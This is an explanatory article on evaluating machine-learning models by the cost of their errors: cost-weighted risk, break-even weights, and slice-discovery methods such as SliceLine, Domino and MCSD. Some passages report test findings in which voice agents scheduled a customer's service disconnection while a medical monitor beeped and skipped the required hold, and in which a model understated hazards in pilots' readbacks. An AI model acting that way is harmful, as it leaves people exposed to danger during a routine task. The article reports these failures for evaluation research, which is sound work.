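# Finding and weighting the inputs where a model's errors cost most

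## What is a high-consequence input subset, and how can an average score hide it?

A high-consequence input subset is the part of a machine-learning model's inputs on which a mistake would do much more harm than an ordinary mistake. For a medical chatbot, it might be the questions about drug doses, and for a system that reads air traffic instructions, it might be the messages that assign an altitude. Evaluators usually grade a model by averaging its results over many inputs, and a plain average counts every input equally. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts a slip in a practice algebra problem, which usually does little harm, with a wrong medication dosage, which may cause an overdose. Both mistakes lower the score on an ordinary benchmark by the same amount.

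### Test sets, errors and slices

Developers train a model on one set of examples and grade it on another, the test set, which they keep out of training. According to the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, the whole field depends on this separation, with developers free to use the training data however they like and models ranked by their performance on the test set. The European Union's AI Act relies on it too, and its definitions, in the European Commission's *Article 3*, describe testing data as the means for "an independent evaluation" of a system before it reaches the market.

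The simplest result of such a test is the error rate, the share of test inputs the model gets wrong. Accuracy is the remaining share. A loss function is a finer measure that gives each prediction a number, with higher numbers for worse predictions. *Model Slicing for Responsible AI* (Godfrey, Golab and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two models that both predict the right class, one with 90% probability and the other with 75%. Both are correct, but the more confident model has the lower loss. *The risk and the loss function*, a tutorial from the French computer science laboratory LORIA, defines a model's "risk" as the average loss it would have over randomly drawn inputs.

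A slice is a subset of inputs that share a describable property, such as photographs taken at night. A slice is weak if the model's error rate on it is clearly higher than its error rate overall. Godfrey and colleagues give a toy test set of 16 loan applications, on which a model gets 13 right, an accuracy of 81%. It is right about all seven women and six of the nine men, but only two of the four men between 30 and 50. Four applicants are far too few to establish that this slice is weak.

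An input's stakes are how much harm an error on it could do, regardless of whether the model makes one. *Adaptive Cost-Sensitive Machine Learning for Autonomous Robot Navigation Failure Prediction* (2026) applies this idea by assigning a cost to each failure in a robot's run. One of its metrics is the share of events with a cost of 5 or more (near-misses and collisions) that the failure predictor caught. An event belongs to this subset because of its cost, whether or not the predictor caught it.

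Many slices have no label that evaluators could use to find them, but evaluators can search a representation space instead. A neural network converts each input into a long list of numbers (an embedding, or the activations of one of its layers), which can be treated as a point in a space where similar inputs tend to lie close together. A region where errors are concentrated may be a weak slice. However, closeness reflects similarity, which can be a poor guide to harm. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, their work on air traffic control, Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026) point out that "climb to FL350" and "climb to FL350 after RIVER" share most of their words but authorise a climb at different times.

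### Cost-weighted risk

An error rate treats every error as one unit. Cost-weighted risk replaces that unit with a cost that can differ from input to input:

R = Σ p(x) × e(x) × c(x)

Here x ranges over the possible inputs, p(x) is the probability that input x occurs in use, e(x) is the probability that the model errs on it, and c(x) is the cost of that error. If c(x) equals 1 everywhere, R is the error rate. Judging a model by its error rate therefore assumes that every error has the same cost, which few people would defend if they had to write it down.

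The European Commission's text of the AI Act similarly defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, separates failure from harm because a safeguard can stop a failure before it reaches anyone. Expected loss is then the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure leads to harm, times the expected severity of that harm. Suppose a refund bot approves a wrong refund in 2% of requests, a server-side check lets one in ten of those through, and each one that gets through costs 300 euros. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.1 × 300, or 60 cents per request.

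Srivastava nonetheless classes a consequence as high based on its inherent severity or irreversibility, even when a control exists. That seems right, since the control may also fail. Nobody has yet validated the framework in practice, but the identity follows from the rules of probability. The identity covers only harm that results from a failure, so it leaves out harm that a system does while working as intended or when someone misuses it.

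### Two models and a break-even weight

Suppose a model will receive 100,000 inputs, 1,000 of them critical. Model A errs on 4% of each kind. Model B errs on 2% of the ordinary inputs and 10% of the critical ones.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on 99,000 ordinary inputs | 3,960 | 1,980 |
| Errors on 1,000 critical inputs | 40 | 100 |
| Accuracy | 96% | 97.9% |
| Total cost if a critical error costs 1 ordinary error | 4,000 | 2,080 |
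| Total cost if it costs 33 | 5,280 | 5,280 |
| Total cost if it costs 500 | 23,960 | 51,980 |

B is more accurate, with about half as many errors as A. But if a critical error counts as much as 500 ordinary ones, B's weighted error total is more than twice A's. Let w be the weight of a critical error, measured in ordinary errors. A's total is then 3,960 + 40w and B's is 1,980 + 100w. Choosing B over A avoids 1,980 ordinary errors but adds 60 critical ones, so the totals are equal at w = 1,980 / 60 = 33. B is the better choice if w is below 33, and A is better if w is above it. The accuracy figures don't show this threshold, and anyone who picks B for its accuracy has in effect set w below 33, probably without noticing.

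The break-even weight also depends on how rare the critical inputs are. With the same error rates but only 100 critical inputs in 100,000, it rises to 333.

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Balanced Accuracy*, computed such a break-even for two real models that judge drone photographs of power-line parts. The smaller model scored 42.0% and the larger 66.6% on balanced accuracy, the mean of the accuracy on sound parts and the accuracy on defective ones. But the larger model passed 63% of the 766 defective parts as normal, while the smaller one passed none. The smaller model raised false alarms on 70% of the sound parts and declined to judge a fifth of the defective ones. In this test set, where 38% of the parts are defective, the smaller model has the lower total cost once a missed defect costs more than 1.8 to 2.7 times as much as a false alarm, depending on the cost of sending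 a declined case to a human.

Defects are far rarer on real power lines than in the test set. At a defect rate of 1%, the break-even rises to between 109 and 148 false alarms, a ratio that Zhang and colleagues would not defend as routine. So weights can reverse an accuracy ranking, but they can do so too easily when the test set overrepresents critical cases.

Lei and colleagues ran a broader comparison of 20 language models on 15,000 questions, each with its own error cost. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best accuracy on answerable questions, at 75%, while Gemini 3.6 Flash had 62%. But Gemini did better on a cost-aware score from 0 to 1, with 0.82 to GPT-5.6 Sol's 0.73. Error costs explain only part of this reversal. Models should refuse half of the questions, and refusing them raises the score. Gemini refused 92% of those questions, and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 62%.

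Weighting errors by harm can change how much work a model appears able to handle while barely changing how methods rank. *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026) compares ways of estimating how far to trust a model's answers to questions about medical images. The order of the methods hardly changed when moderate-harm errors counted three times as much as low-harm errors and high-harm errors counted nine times as much. But on one of the datasets, the share of the weighted workload that the model could answer within a 20% error limit fell by roughly half. An evaluator who wanted only the best method could have ignored the weights there, but a hospital deciding how many questions to hand over to the model would have needed them.

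### Weak slices and high-consequence subsets

Model A errs on 4% of its critical inputs, the same rate as everywhere else, so a search for weak slices (subsets with unusually high error rates) would find nothing. Yet its 40 critical errors, 1% of all its errors, account for 83% of its total cost when w is 500. Most of Model B's cost also comes from critical inputs, but its error rate is unusually high there, so the same search could find the problem.

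In radiology, the two kinds of subset have coincided. Oakden-Rayner reported in 2019 that models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays relied on the presence of a chest drain, a device that doctors typically insert as treatment. These models often miss a collapsed lung when the image shows no drain. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* presents this as a weak slice in which a missed diagnosis could threaten a patient's life. Many X-ray collections do not record which patients had a drain, so an evaluator using them could not look the slice up.

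The same lab's audit of an image classifier suggested that the model had trouble recognising race cars and cars photographed from the inside. The lab remarks that Waymo, which makes self-driving vehicles, may not care much about car interiors, whereas a Formula 1 broadcaster would care a lot about race cars. An error count can reveal both weaknesses, but how much they matter depends on who uses the model and for what, so finding a weak slice is not enough to identify the high-consequence subset. A list of the inputs where errors would be grave is also not enough, because it doesn't show how often the model errs on them. Cost-weighted risk multiplies the frequency of errors by their severity, so an evaluator has to measure both.

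### Where the consequence sits

In the two-model example, each input as a whole is either critical or ordinary. Often, though, only part of an output has serious consequences. A spoken instruction to a pilot may contain a greeting, a callsign and an altitude, and only some of these, if wrong, can bring two aircraft too close together. Chang and colleagues had 40 air traffic controllers rate how serious it would be to miss or misread each type of information, and used the ratings to build a score. It gives 0.39 out of 1 to an output that names the wrong controller to contact ("singapore tower" for "singapore ground") and 0.02 to one that changes flight level 240 to 250. A plain weighted average gives the same outputs 0.92 and 0.68, so the one with the wrong altitude still gets a passable score.

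*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes a similar approach for software that reads financial documents, with an error rate for critical fields alone and separate limits on errors in amounts, currencies and plus or minus signs.

How wrong an answer is can matter as much as which question the model got wrong. In *ERRORQUAKE*, Wang (2026) graded the answers of 21 freely downloadable language models on a severity scale from 0 to 4, with small imprecisions near the bottom and invented facts at the top. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B had the same error rate, 58.6%, but in the curves Wang fitted to the graver errors, the number of errors at or above a given severity falls by a factor of about 4.5 per point for DeepSeek and about 13 for Ministral. The ranking of the models by this measure changed almost completely when Wang merged the scale's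 nine levels into five, so the figures are less reliable than the general point that models with the same error rate can differ in how severe their errors are.

Errors also differ in kind: a miss overlooks something that is there, and a false alarm reports something that is not. The two errors among the men between 30 and 50 in the toy loan data were refusing a loan to a man who repaid and granting one to a man who did not, and a lender probably wouldn't consider them equally serious. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gave the standard treatment. A table lists a cost for every pairing of predicted and true class, and the best prediction is the one with the lowest expected cost. Suppose a scan has a 10% chance of showing a tumour, and a miss costs as much as 20 false alarms. Reporting "clear" has an expected cost of 0.1 × 20 = 2, and reporting "tumour" has an expected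 cost of 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so the system should report a tumour even though there probably isn't one.

Two models with similar scores can differ in whether they understate or overstate danger. Chang and colleagues also tested whether models could judge the danger in a faulty readback, the pilot's repetition of an instruction. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-Plus had almost equal scores for understanding instructions (0.338 and 0.343), and each assigned the right level of danger in about half of cases. But GPT-4o-mini understated the danger in 46% of all cases, compared with 5% for Qwen-Plus. Nearly all of GPT-4o-mini's misjudgements would leave a hazard in place, while most of Qwen-Plus's would lead to a needless check.

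In *Almost Human, Except When It Matters*, Mangla (2026) reports a test of 28 voice agents, systems that answer phone calls and act on them. All 28 underreacted to important sounds more often than they overreacted. When a sound on the line should have led to a protective action, the agents carried out the routine request 41% of the time. On calls with no such sound, they overreacted 12% of the time. In one scenario, a customer agrees to have service disconnected while a medical monitor beeps in the background. The four leading systems all identified the beeping, but three scheduled the disconnection and none applied the hold that utility rules require.

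This raises several practical questions that build on one another. The first is how an evaluator can find weak slices, either with labeled data or with only a representation space to search, and when to believe the results. The second is how people can identify high-stakes inputs before the model has failed on any of them. Someone must then set the weights and combine them into a score, and only evidence can show whether such scores predict safer driving or change how medical and factual answers are judged. Testing only the severe cases also has pitfalls. Evaluation is harder still when nobody knows which subset matters, or when failures are too rare to show up in a sample. The last question is how much of this the evidence supports.

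## How are weak slices found when the data carry labels?

If every test input has descriptive labels, software can group the inputs by label and compare the groups' error rates. A health service's records, for example, might give each patient's region, age and reason for writing. A list of conditions joined by AND, such as "region = north AND age over 60", then defines a slice, and anyone who reads it can tell which inputs belong. Researchers call each condition a predicate and the whole list a conjunction.

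Liu, Rosen and Suganthan G. C. (2022), in *AutoSlicer*, state the search problem formally. Let ψ be a metric such as accuracy, S a slice and D the whole test set. The search looks for slices on which the difference

Δ = ψ(S) − ψ(D)

is too far from zero to be a plausible accident. The user sets a threshold for the p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the slice were really no different from the whole. The user also sets a minimum number of examples, since a slice containing one wrong answer has an error rate of 100%, and a maximum number of conditions, since long conjunctions are hard to interpret. The same method can compare two models on each slice, which would reveal a new version that is better on average but worse for some group.

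Weak slices are hard to find because there are so many candidates. With 20 features of ten values each, there are 200 slices with one condition, 19,000 with two, 1.1 million with three and 48 million with four. With no limit on the number of conditions, there are more than 10²⁰. A search can't just keep adding conditions to the worst slices it has found, because an added condition may raise or lower the error rate. But an added condition can never increase the number of examples or the number of errors in a slice, and the faster searches depend on these two facts.

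### Slice Finder

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) describes Slice Finder, which compares the average loss on each slice with the average loss on all the remaining examples. A slice must pass Welch's t-test, a standard comparison of two averages, which checks that its higher loss is unlikely to be chance. With a lot of data, even a trivial gap can pass this test, so the slice's effect size must also reach a threshold that the user picks. The effect size is the gap between the two averages relative to the typical spread of individual losses.

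The search goes level by level:

1. Slice Finder sorts numerical features into ranges and forms every slice with one condition.
2. It sets aside the slices with too small an effect size and runs the t-test on the others, largest first.
3. It reports each slice that passes and does not divide it further, because any part of it would be smaller and take longer to describe.
4. It adds a condition to each slice that failed and repeats the process, until it has as many slices as the user asked for.

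Chung and colleagues tried this on a model that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. The largest slice they reported was married people, with 14,065 of about 30,000 records and an effect size of 0.58. A search on 1/128 of the records was about a hundred times faster and found mostly the same slices (an agreement of 0.88 out of 1). However, that experiment treated every slice as statistically significant, so it doesn't show how many would have passed the t-test on about 230 records.

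Step 3 saves a lot of work but can make Slice Finder miss the worst slice. Once "married" is on the list, Slice Finder never checks smaller groups of married people, and the model may do far worse on one of them.

### SliceLine

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, made this objection and replaced the two tests with a single score:

score = α × (slice's average error / overall average error − 1) − (1 − α) × (n / slice size − 1)

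Here n is the size of the test set and α, between 0 and 1, sets how much error matters relative to size. The first part raises the score of slices with high error rates, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The whole test set scores 0. SliceLine returns the highest-scoring slices above 0 that meet a minimum size, by default 1% of the data or 32 examples, whichever is larger.

The table shows the first level of such a search on invented data, with α set to 0.95. A model sorted 10,000 patient messages by urgency and got 1,000 wrong.

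| Condition | Messages | Errors | Error rate | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| age over 60 | 2,000 | 320 | 16% | 0.37 |
| region = north | 2,500 | 300 | 12% | 0.04 |
| topic = medication dose | 1,000 | 80 | 8% | −0.64 |
| channel = app | 1,500 | 15 | 1% | −1.14 |
| interpreter = yes | 80 | 32 | 40% | too small |

SliceLine discards the interpreter slice and every slice inside it, because they would all be below the minimum of 100 messages. It then pairs up the remaining conditions and calculates the highest score each pair could have before checking it against the data. A pair that includes "channel = app" can contain at most 15 errors, which caps its score at −1.14, so SliceLine drops all such pairs.

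The pair "region = north AND age over 60" could contain up to 300 errors. If it contained only those errors, it would score 6.93, so it is worth counting. Suppose it has 500 messages and 150 errors. Its error rate is then 30% and its score is 0.95, higher than the score of either condition alone. Slice Finder, with an effect-size threshold of 0.2, would have reported "age over 60" (effect size 0.23) and never tested the pair.

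At the next level, a slice with three conditions is a candidate only if all three pairs of those conditions survived. SliceLine also drops any candidate whose best possible score is no higher than the score of the lowest-scoring slice on its current list of results. None of these rules can remove a slice that belongs on the final list, so the result is exact for the chosen score.

A dataset from the advertising company Criteo had 192 million rows and 75.6 million possible single conditions, of which only 209 covered enough rows. The search reached combinations of six conditions in 42 minutes on a computer cluster. When features were strongly correlated, pruning worked less well, and Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions. Kotsampougioukoglou and Tsoumakos repeated the study's experiments and got results that agreed with the originals.

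AutoSlicer saves computation with an inexact search that first expands the slices that came closest to being significant. On census data, testing all 63,861 candidates with up to three conditions took 412,000 seconds of processor time and found 303 significant slices. The prioritised search took 50,800 seconds and found 374. It found more partly because the significance test uses random resampling. On two larger datasets, only the prioritised search finished within eight hours. With so many candidates and a p-value threshold of 1%, chance alone could produce hundreds of "significant" slices, so an evaluator should treat the reported slices as possible weaknesses that still need checking.

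### How much should size count?

Chung and colleagues considered a weighted sum of size and loss but rejected it because users would have no clear basis for setting the weight. Their concern seems justified in the invented data. Without the minimum size, the interpreter slice would score −3.35 at α = 0.95 and 1.73 at α = 0.99, almost level with the northern over-60s at 1.79, and few users could say which value of α is right. Sagadeeva and Boehm describe 0.5 as the balanced setting but mostly use 0.95 in their own experiments. At 0.5, no slice can score above zero, because a slice can't contain more than all of the errors.

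Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Subgroup Discovery at Every Support Threshold*, object to any score that combines a group's size with its deviation. They simulated a group that really differed from the rest of the data and a larger one that didn't. With 30 examples from the real group, a size-weighted score ranked the larger group first in more than 20% of trials. They prefer to let the user set a minimum size and then search for the most unusual group that meets it.

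They also prove that, if the data divide into regions with uniform behaviour, the best such group consists of whole regions plus at most part of one more. Its description may therefore need an OR, as in "northern patients over 60, or app users under 18". Slice Finder and SliceLine combine conditions only with AND, so they would report such a group in pieces or miss it.

For an evaluator worried about harm, an explicit minimum slice size seems better than a weight hidden in a score, because it at least makes clear which groups the search has ignored.

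### When the labels have to be made first

All of these searches need columns to search. In 2025, the survey by Godfrey and colleagues still listed slicing large language models as an open problem, partly because it is unclear which attributes should describe a free-text task. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) has since run SliceLine on language-model test results, using simple properties of the questions as labels. One slice had an error rate of 88%, but the paper treats it as a candidate rather than a confirmed finding.

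In practice, people slice by whatever is easy to compute. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) examined the 20 most popular text projects on ZenoHub, a site for sharing model evaluations, and found that nearly all the slices came from existing labels, text length or simple pattern matching. Keyword searches can miss most of the inputs on a topic. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6% of the reviews about location. A longer pattern, which the researchers wrote after studying 30% of the relevant reviews, found 65%.

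The tool SemSlicer uses a language model to label the data. Suppose a developer notices that a toxicity filter has flagged a few harmless comments about Muslims. These errors don't show whether the filter is worse on such comments overall, because the developer hasn't looked at the ones it judged correctly. The developer gives SemSlicer the criterion "Muslim", and it turns this into a question, "Is the text related to Muslim?". A strong model answers the question for eight sample comments. A smaller, cheaper model then uses those answers as examples to label every comment in the dataset. The developer can then measure the filter's accuracy on the whole slice.

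As suspected, the filter was less accurate on comments that referred to Muslims. On a set of 6,000 online comments, its accuracy was 93.5% overall, 87.3% on the comments that human annotators had marked as belonging to this group, and 88.5% on the comments that SemSlicer had put in it.

Yang, Hong and colleagues tested the tool on 26 slices with known members, in four datasets. They measured F1, which is high only if a slice includes most of the right examples and few wrong ones. It averaged 71.6% for the best automatic setup and 75.9% when a person helped write the question. The automatic version identified all seven slices that were truly weak and wrongly flagged one other. The labels had many errors but were good enough to identify weak slices, although 26 slices is a small test.

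Some of the labels counted as SemSlicer's mistakes may have been correct. The researchers checked 40 comments that SemSlicer had included in a slice and the human annotators had not, and judged that 24 of them belonged there. Labelling the 6,000 comments for one slice cost between $0.26 and $9.56, compared with an estimated $432 for crowdworkers. The study used GPT-4 Turbo and the much smaller Flan-T5, and current models would probably label more accurately.

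### Generating the attributes as well

SemSlicer needs a person to suspect a problem first. HiBug2, a system for image models by Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025), uses a multimodal GPT model to propose the attributes. The GPT model compares pairs of images, lists their differences, and lists features that might make the task hard. The attributes describe the main object (such as an animal's pose), the background (such as clutter) and the image as a whole (such as sharpness). The GPT model then tags every image with them.

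HiBug2 searches combinations of attributes level by level, much as SliceLine does, and drops any with fewer than ten images. This search was about 115 times as fast as brute force for combinations of three attributes and 510 times as fast for four. HiBug2 then removes any slice where the model does better than on the broader slice it came from, since the extra condition doesn't help explain the errors.

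Chen and colleagues looked for slices defined by three attributes on which a model's performance was at least 0.2 below its overall score. For three models that classify five kinds of bear, including teddy bears, they found 1,086, 499 and 384 such slices. One model, ResNet18, tended to confuse white teddy bears with polar bears. Another, BLIP, tended to call black bears sloth bears when something man-made, such as a zoo fence, was in the picture, a pattern that a search limited to the animal's own features would have missed.

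Over a thousand slices in a few thousand pictures of bears can't all be separate faults. To see how they were related, Chen and colleagues repaired one. They gave ResNet18 further training on 20 new images of white, sitting teddy bears and then measured its accuracy on three kinds of data:

| Data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired slice | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Weak slices that share a tag with it | 84.0% | 86.2% |
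| Weak slices that share no tag with it | 82.9% | 79.1% |

The related slices improved slightly, which suggests that they share a cause with the repaired one. The unrelated slices got worse, probably because the model overfit to the 20 images. This was one repair of one slice, so the sizes of these effects could easily differ elsewhere. If the unrelated slices include high-stakes inputs, repairing the weakest slice could make the model more dangerous, and a developer would need to re-test those inputs to find out.

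In a larger test, Chen and colleagues added 500 training images from the weakest slices, and accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%. Adding 500 random images instead raised it to 81.7%, so more than half of the gain came from having more data.

### What the labels leave out

Slicing by label misses any group of inputs that no label describes. *BehaviorBox* (2025) notes this limit for slicing by metadata, and the chest X-rays without a record of chest drains are an example. Generated attributes reduce the problem, but they cover only what the labelling model proposes and can recognise. Searching a model's representation space instead produces slices that are harder to describe.

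A weak slice can also be missing from the test set. HiBug2 tries to predict such slices by swapping one tag of a known weak slice for a similar one, or by asking the GPT model for difficult combinations. Performance on the predicted slices was 7.6% to 64.6% lower than overall, depending on the task and method.

### Ranking by cost instead of error rate

The searches described so far rank slices by errors and size, not by harm. SliceLine would not report the medication-dose messages in the invented data, because their error rate is below average.

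SliceLine takes a list with one error value per example, and each value can be any number from zero upwards. Both the open-source Python package *Sliceline* on PyPI and the version in Apache SystemDS accept such a list as input. An evaluator can therefore multiply each error by its cost and run the same search.

Suppose an error about a dose does as much harm as 20 errors of any other kind, and that 30 of the errors on over-60s and 20 of the errors on the northern slice are about doses.

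| Condition | Errors | Total cost | Score by errors | Score by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| topic = medication dose | 80 | 1,600 | −0.64 | 4.63 |
| age over 60 | 320 | 890 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| region = north | 300 | 680 | 0.04 | −0.07 |

The dose messages move from last place to first. They would rank first among these three conditions at any weight above about 2.7, so the evaluator needn't defend a weight of exactly 20. However, the weighted search finds slices with more than their share of the weighted risk, whether their errors are frequent or just heavily weighted, so it is no longer a search for weak slices.

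Published methods have come close to this. Of the 12 that Godfrey and colleagues compare, two, FACTS and REACT, can rank slices by a cost, but it is the cost of recourse, meaning how much a rejected applicant would have to change to be accepted. Among rejected applicants in the survey's toy loan data, the under-30s would need the largest rises in income, followed by women, and the model made no errors on either group.

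Sivaraman, Li and Perer (2025) built *Divisi*, a tool that lets analysts choose several ranking measures, which could include a measure of harm, and change their weights as they explore. They applied it to prompts that provoke unsafe responses from language models. None of these three methods includes a measure of the harm an error does, so the evaluator would have to supply one.

Weighting by cost also misses two kinds of slice. The 80 interpreter messages are still excluded because they fall below the minimum size, however serious the errors on them. SliceLine also discards, at the first level, any slice on which the model has made no errors yet, because its total cost is zero at any weight. If such a slice contains only a few hundred examples, the model may still fail on it often enough in use to do serious harm.

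## How are weak regions found in a model's representation space?

When no label identifies the inputs a model handles badly, as with the chest drains, an evaluator can search for them among the vectors in a representation space. If the X-rays without drains have similar vectors and the model often gets them wrong, its errors will cluster in one region. The search requires only the vectors, the true labels and the model's predictions.

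### Why errors with a shared cause lie together

Wang, Adebayo and colleagues (2023), in *Error Discovery By Clustering Influence Embeddings*, put this intuition into mathematical form. They call two predictions "wrong for the same reason" if the same training examples influenced both. A training example's influence on a test input is roughly how much the loss on that input would change if developers removed the example and retrained the model. In the simplest case, which considers only the last layer of the model, two inputs tend to end up in the same group when this product is high:

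(y − p) · (y′ − p′) × (x · x′)

For the first input, x is its vector in the last layer, y is the true label (1 for the right class and 0 for the others) and p is the list of predicted probabilities. A prime (′) marks the same quantities for the second input. The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results.

Suppose the classes are "collapsed lung" and "clear", and the model gives a collapsed lung a probability of only 10%. Then y − p is (0.9, −0.9). The first factor is 1.62 for two such misses, 0.09 for a miss and another collapsed lung that the model identifies with 95% confidence, and −1.62 for a miss and a false alarm made with the same 90% confidence as the miss. The first factor therefore separates kinds of mistake, and the second measures how similar the inputs are. Both are high for two missed collapsed lungs on X-rays without drains, if the network gives those X-rays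 similar vectors.

K-means, a plain clustering method, divides the inputs into a chosen number of compact groups by similarity alone. It ignores whether the model was right, so it can easily scatter the errors among correctly classified neighbours. Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022) found in *Domino* that adding each input's loss to its vector as one more number often still fails to reveal weak slices, probably because one number has little effect among hundreds.

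### Domino

Domino is the method behind the Stanford AI Lab audit that turned up race cars and car interiors. It works in three steps.

The first step is to embed the inputs in a space that also contains text. For ordinary photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. CLIP gives a photograph and a matching description similar vectors. For X-rays and brain-wave recordings, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained their own embedding models on these inputs paired with doctors' reports.

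The second step is to fit a mixture model, which assumes that the data come from several overlapping clusters. Each cluster has a typical position and spread in the embedding space, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. Domino adjusts the clusters to maximise

ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ

where i runs over the inputs and j over the clusters. P(Sⱼ) is the share of inputs in cluster j. The other factors are the probabilities of seeing the input's embedding zᵢ, true label yᵢ and predicted label ŷᵢ in that cluster. The exponent γ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding.

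The value of γ can determine whether an error is grouped with similar errors. Suppose a model fails to recognise a photograph of a car's dashboard as a car, and there are two equally large clusters, A containing recognised cars and B containing missed cars. The photograph's embedding is 1,000 times as probable in A. The prediction "not a car" has a probability of 5% in A and 80% in B, so it is 16 times as probable in B. With γ = 1, the photograph is about 63 times as likely to belong to A, so it is grouped with the recognised cars. With γ = 10, the factor of 16 becomes 16¹⁰, about a trillion, which far outweighs the factor of 1,000, so the photograph is grouped with the missed cars.

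Eyuboglu and colleagues used γ = 10 in their experiments. They advise lowering γ if the slices look incoherent and raising it if the model does well on them. They used 20 and 40 in two demonstrations in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, so the right value evidently varies by task.

The mixture model also produces clusters where the evaluated model is right. Domino therefore fits 25 clusters and keeps those where the distribution of true labels differs most from the distribution of predictions. It initializes each cluster mostly with inputs from one combination of true label and prediction, because initializing with k-means produced clusters that mixed errors with correct predictions.

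In the third step, Domino describes each slice. It averages the embeddings in the slice and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. For a slice of car interiors, the subtraction removes what all cars have in common. Domino then compares the result with the embeddings of thousands of phrases, such as "a photo of" followed by a common word, and returns the closest.

Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a necktie detector on photographs in which people with neckties usually also wore glasses. Among people without neckties, the model was correct for 99% overall but for only about half of those who wore glasses. Domino's best slice consisted almost entirely of people with glasses and no necktie, and Domino's description of the slice matched. On the car classifier, however, one of the slices had no visible theme. A later user study tested whether people draw the right conclusions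 from such slices.

### How often Domino succeeds

A few good examples cannot show how many weak slices a method misses. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore built 1,235 test cases, each with a model that does worse on a known slice. They altered the training data so that the slice was rare, went against a misleading correlation, or had many wrong labels. A model counted as weak on the slice if its accuracy there was at least 10 percentage points lower than elsewhere.

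Domino found the known slice in 36% of the cases, and earlier methods found it in at most 23%. The 36% may slightly understate Domino's performance, because Domino may also have found real weak slices that the benchmark didn't count. Even so, if Domino finds nothing alarming, that is only weak evidence that the model has no serious weak slices.

The benchmark also measured precision-at-10, which is the share of a discovered slice's ten best-fitting inputs that belong to the known slice. On rare and mislabelled slices of ordinary photographs, Domino's mixture model averaged 0.64, about twice the score of the next-best method with the same embeddings. On slices that broke a correlation, it did worse than a much simpler method that ignored the embeddings and grouped inputs by true label and prediction. Those groups are a good place to look first when someone suspects that a model has learned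 a shortcut.

Domino's descriptions were correct about as often as its slices were. For photographs, it ranked the name of the known slice, or a synonym, first in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice.

### GEORGE, Spotlight and influence embeddings

GEORGE, a 2020 method that Domino outperformed, compresses the embeddings to a few dimensions and then looks for clusters within each class. It can split the "collapsed lung" class into patients with and without drains, but only if that difference stands out after the compression.

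Spotlight, from 2021, adjusts the position and size of a round region in the representation space to maximise the average loss inside it. A minimum size, typically 2% of the data, prevents the region from shrinking onto a few large errors. But Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that the loss does not distinguish a miss from a false alarm, so one region can contain both. This is a serious drawback when one kind of error does more harm than the other.

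Influence embeddings followed in 2023. A full list of influences would have one number for every training example, so Wang and colleagues compress it to about 100 numbers and run k-means on these. They don't need a weight like γ, since the formula already accounts for the type of mistake. In Domino's benchmark, their method scored higher than Domino in eight of nine combinations of data type and slice type. On rare slices of photographs, its precision-at-10 was 0.65, compared with 0.40 for Domino.

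An evaluator can also identify the training examples that most hurt the model's performance on a slice. In a test on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, one slice combined vine snakes with analogue clocks, a grouping no one would have thought to define in advance. The most harmful training images all contained a clock hand, which resembles a thin snake.

On a set of 7,600 news articles, nine slices with a combined accuracy of 3% contained most of the model's 475 errors. In one slice, the model had classified every business story as world news. Another held mostly stories labeled technology that the model had classified as business. Many of these were about technology companies, so the labels may have been wrong. A wrong label can look like a weakness of the model, and only someone who reads the examples can tell which it is.

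### Optimising error and coherence together

Clustering methods get coherence indirectly, by grouping points that are close together. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) measure coherence directly and maximise it along with the loss. They link each input to its nearest neighbours in the embedding space, and count a slice as compact if its members have many links to one another.

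Measuring coherence by links is better than measuring how widely the points spread in one respect, because spread can make a narrower group look less coherent. In a collection of celebrity portraits, the embeddings of blond men had a higher variance than those of all blond people (39.6 against 36.2). The link-based measure rose each time Yu and colleagues narrowed a group of portraits by hair colour or sex.

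Their algorithm, MCSD, gives each input a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ lᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ wⱼ qᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the loss on input i, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. The weights may add up to no more than a chosen share of the dataset. The inputs with the highest weights form the slice.

Suppose the slice may contain four images. Four unconnected images with a loss of 3 each score 12. Four images with a loss of 2 each score 8 for loss, but if each is a neighbour of the other three, they have 12 links. With λ = 0.5, the links add 6, which gives the connected group the higher score, 14. Below λ = 1/3, the unconnected group would score higher. The user has to choose λ, like γ in Domino, and the choice can change which weakness ranks first.

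On 886 of the benchmark's test cases, MCSD had higher precision-at-10 than Domino, with 47% against 36% for slices that broke a correlation, 61% against 53% for rare slices, and 61% against 52% for mislabelled slices. MCSD also had the best compactness, but this is weaker evidence because the method maximises compactness.

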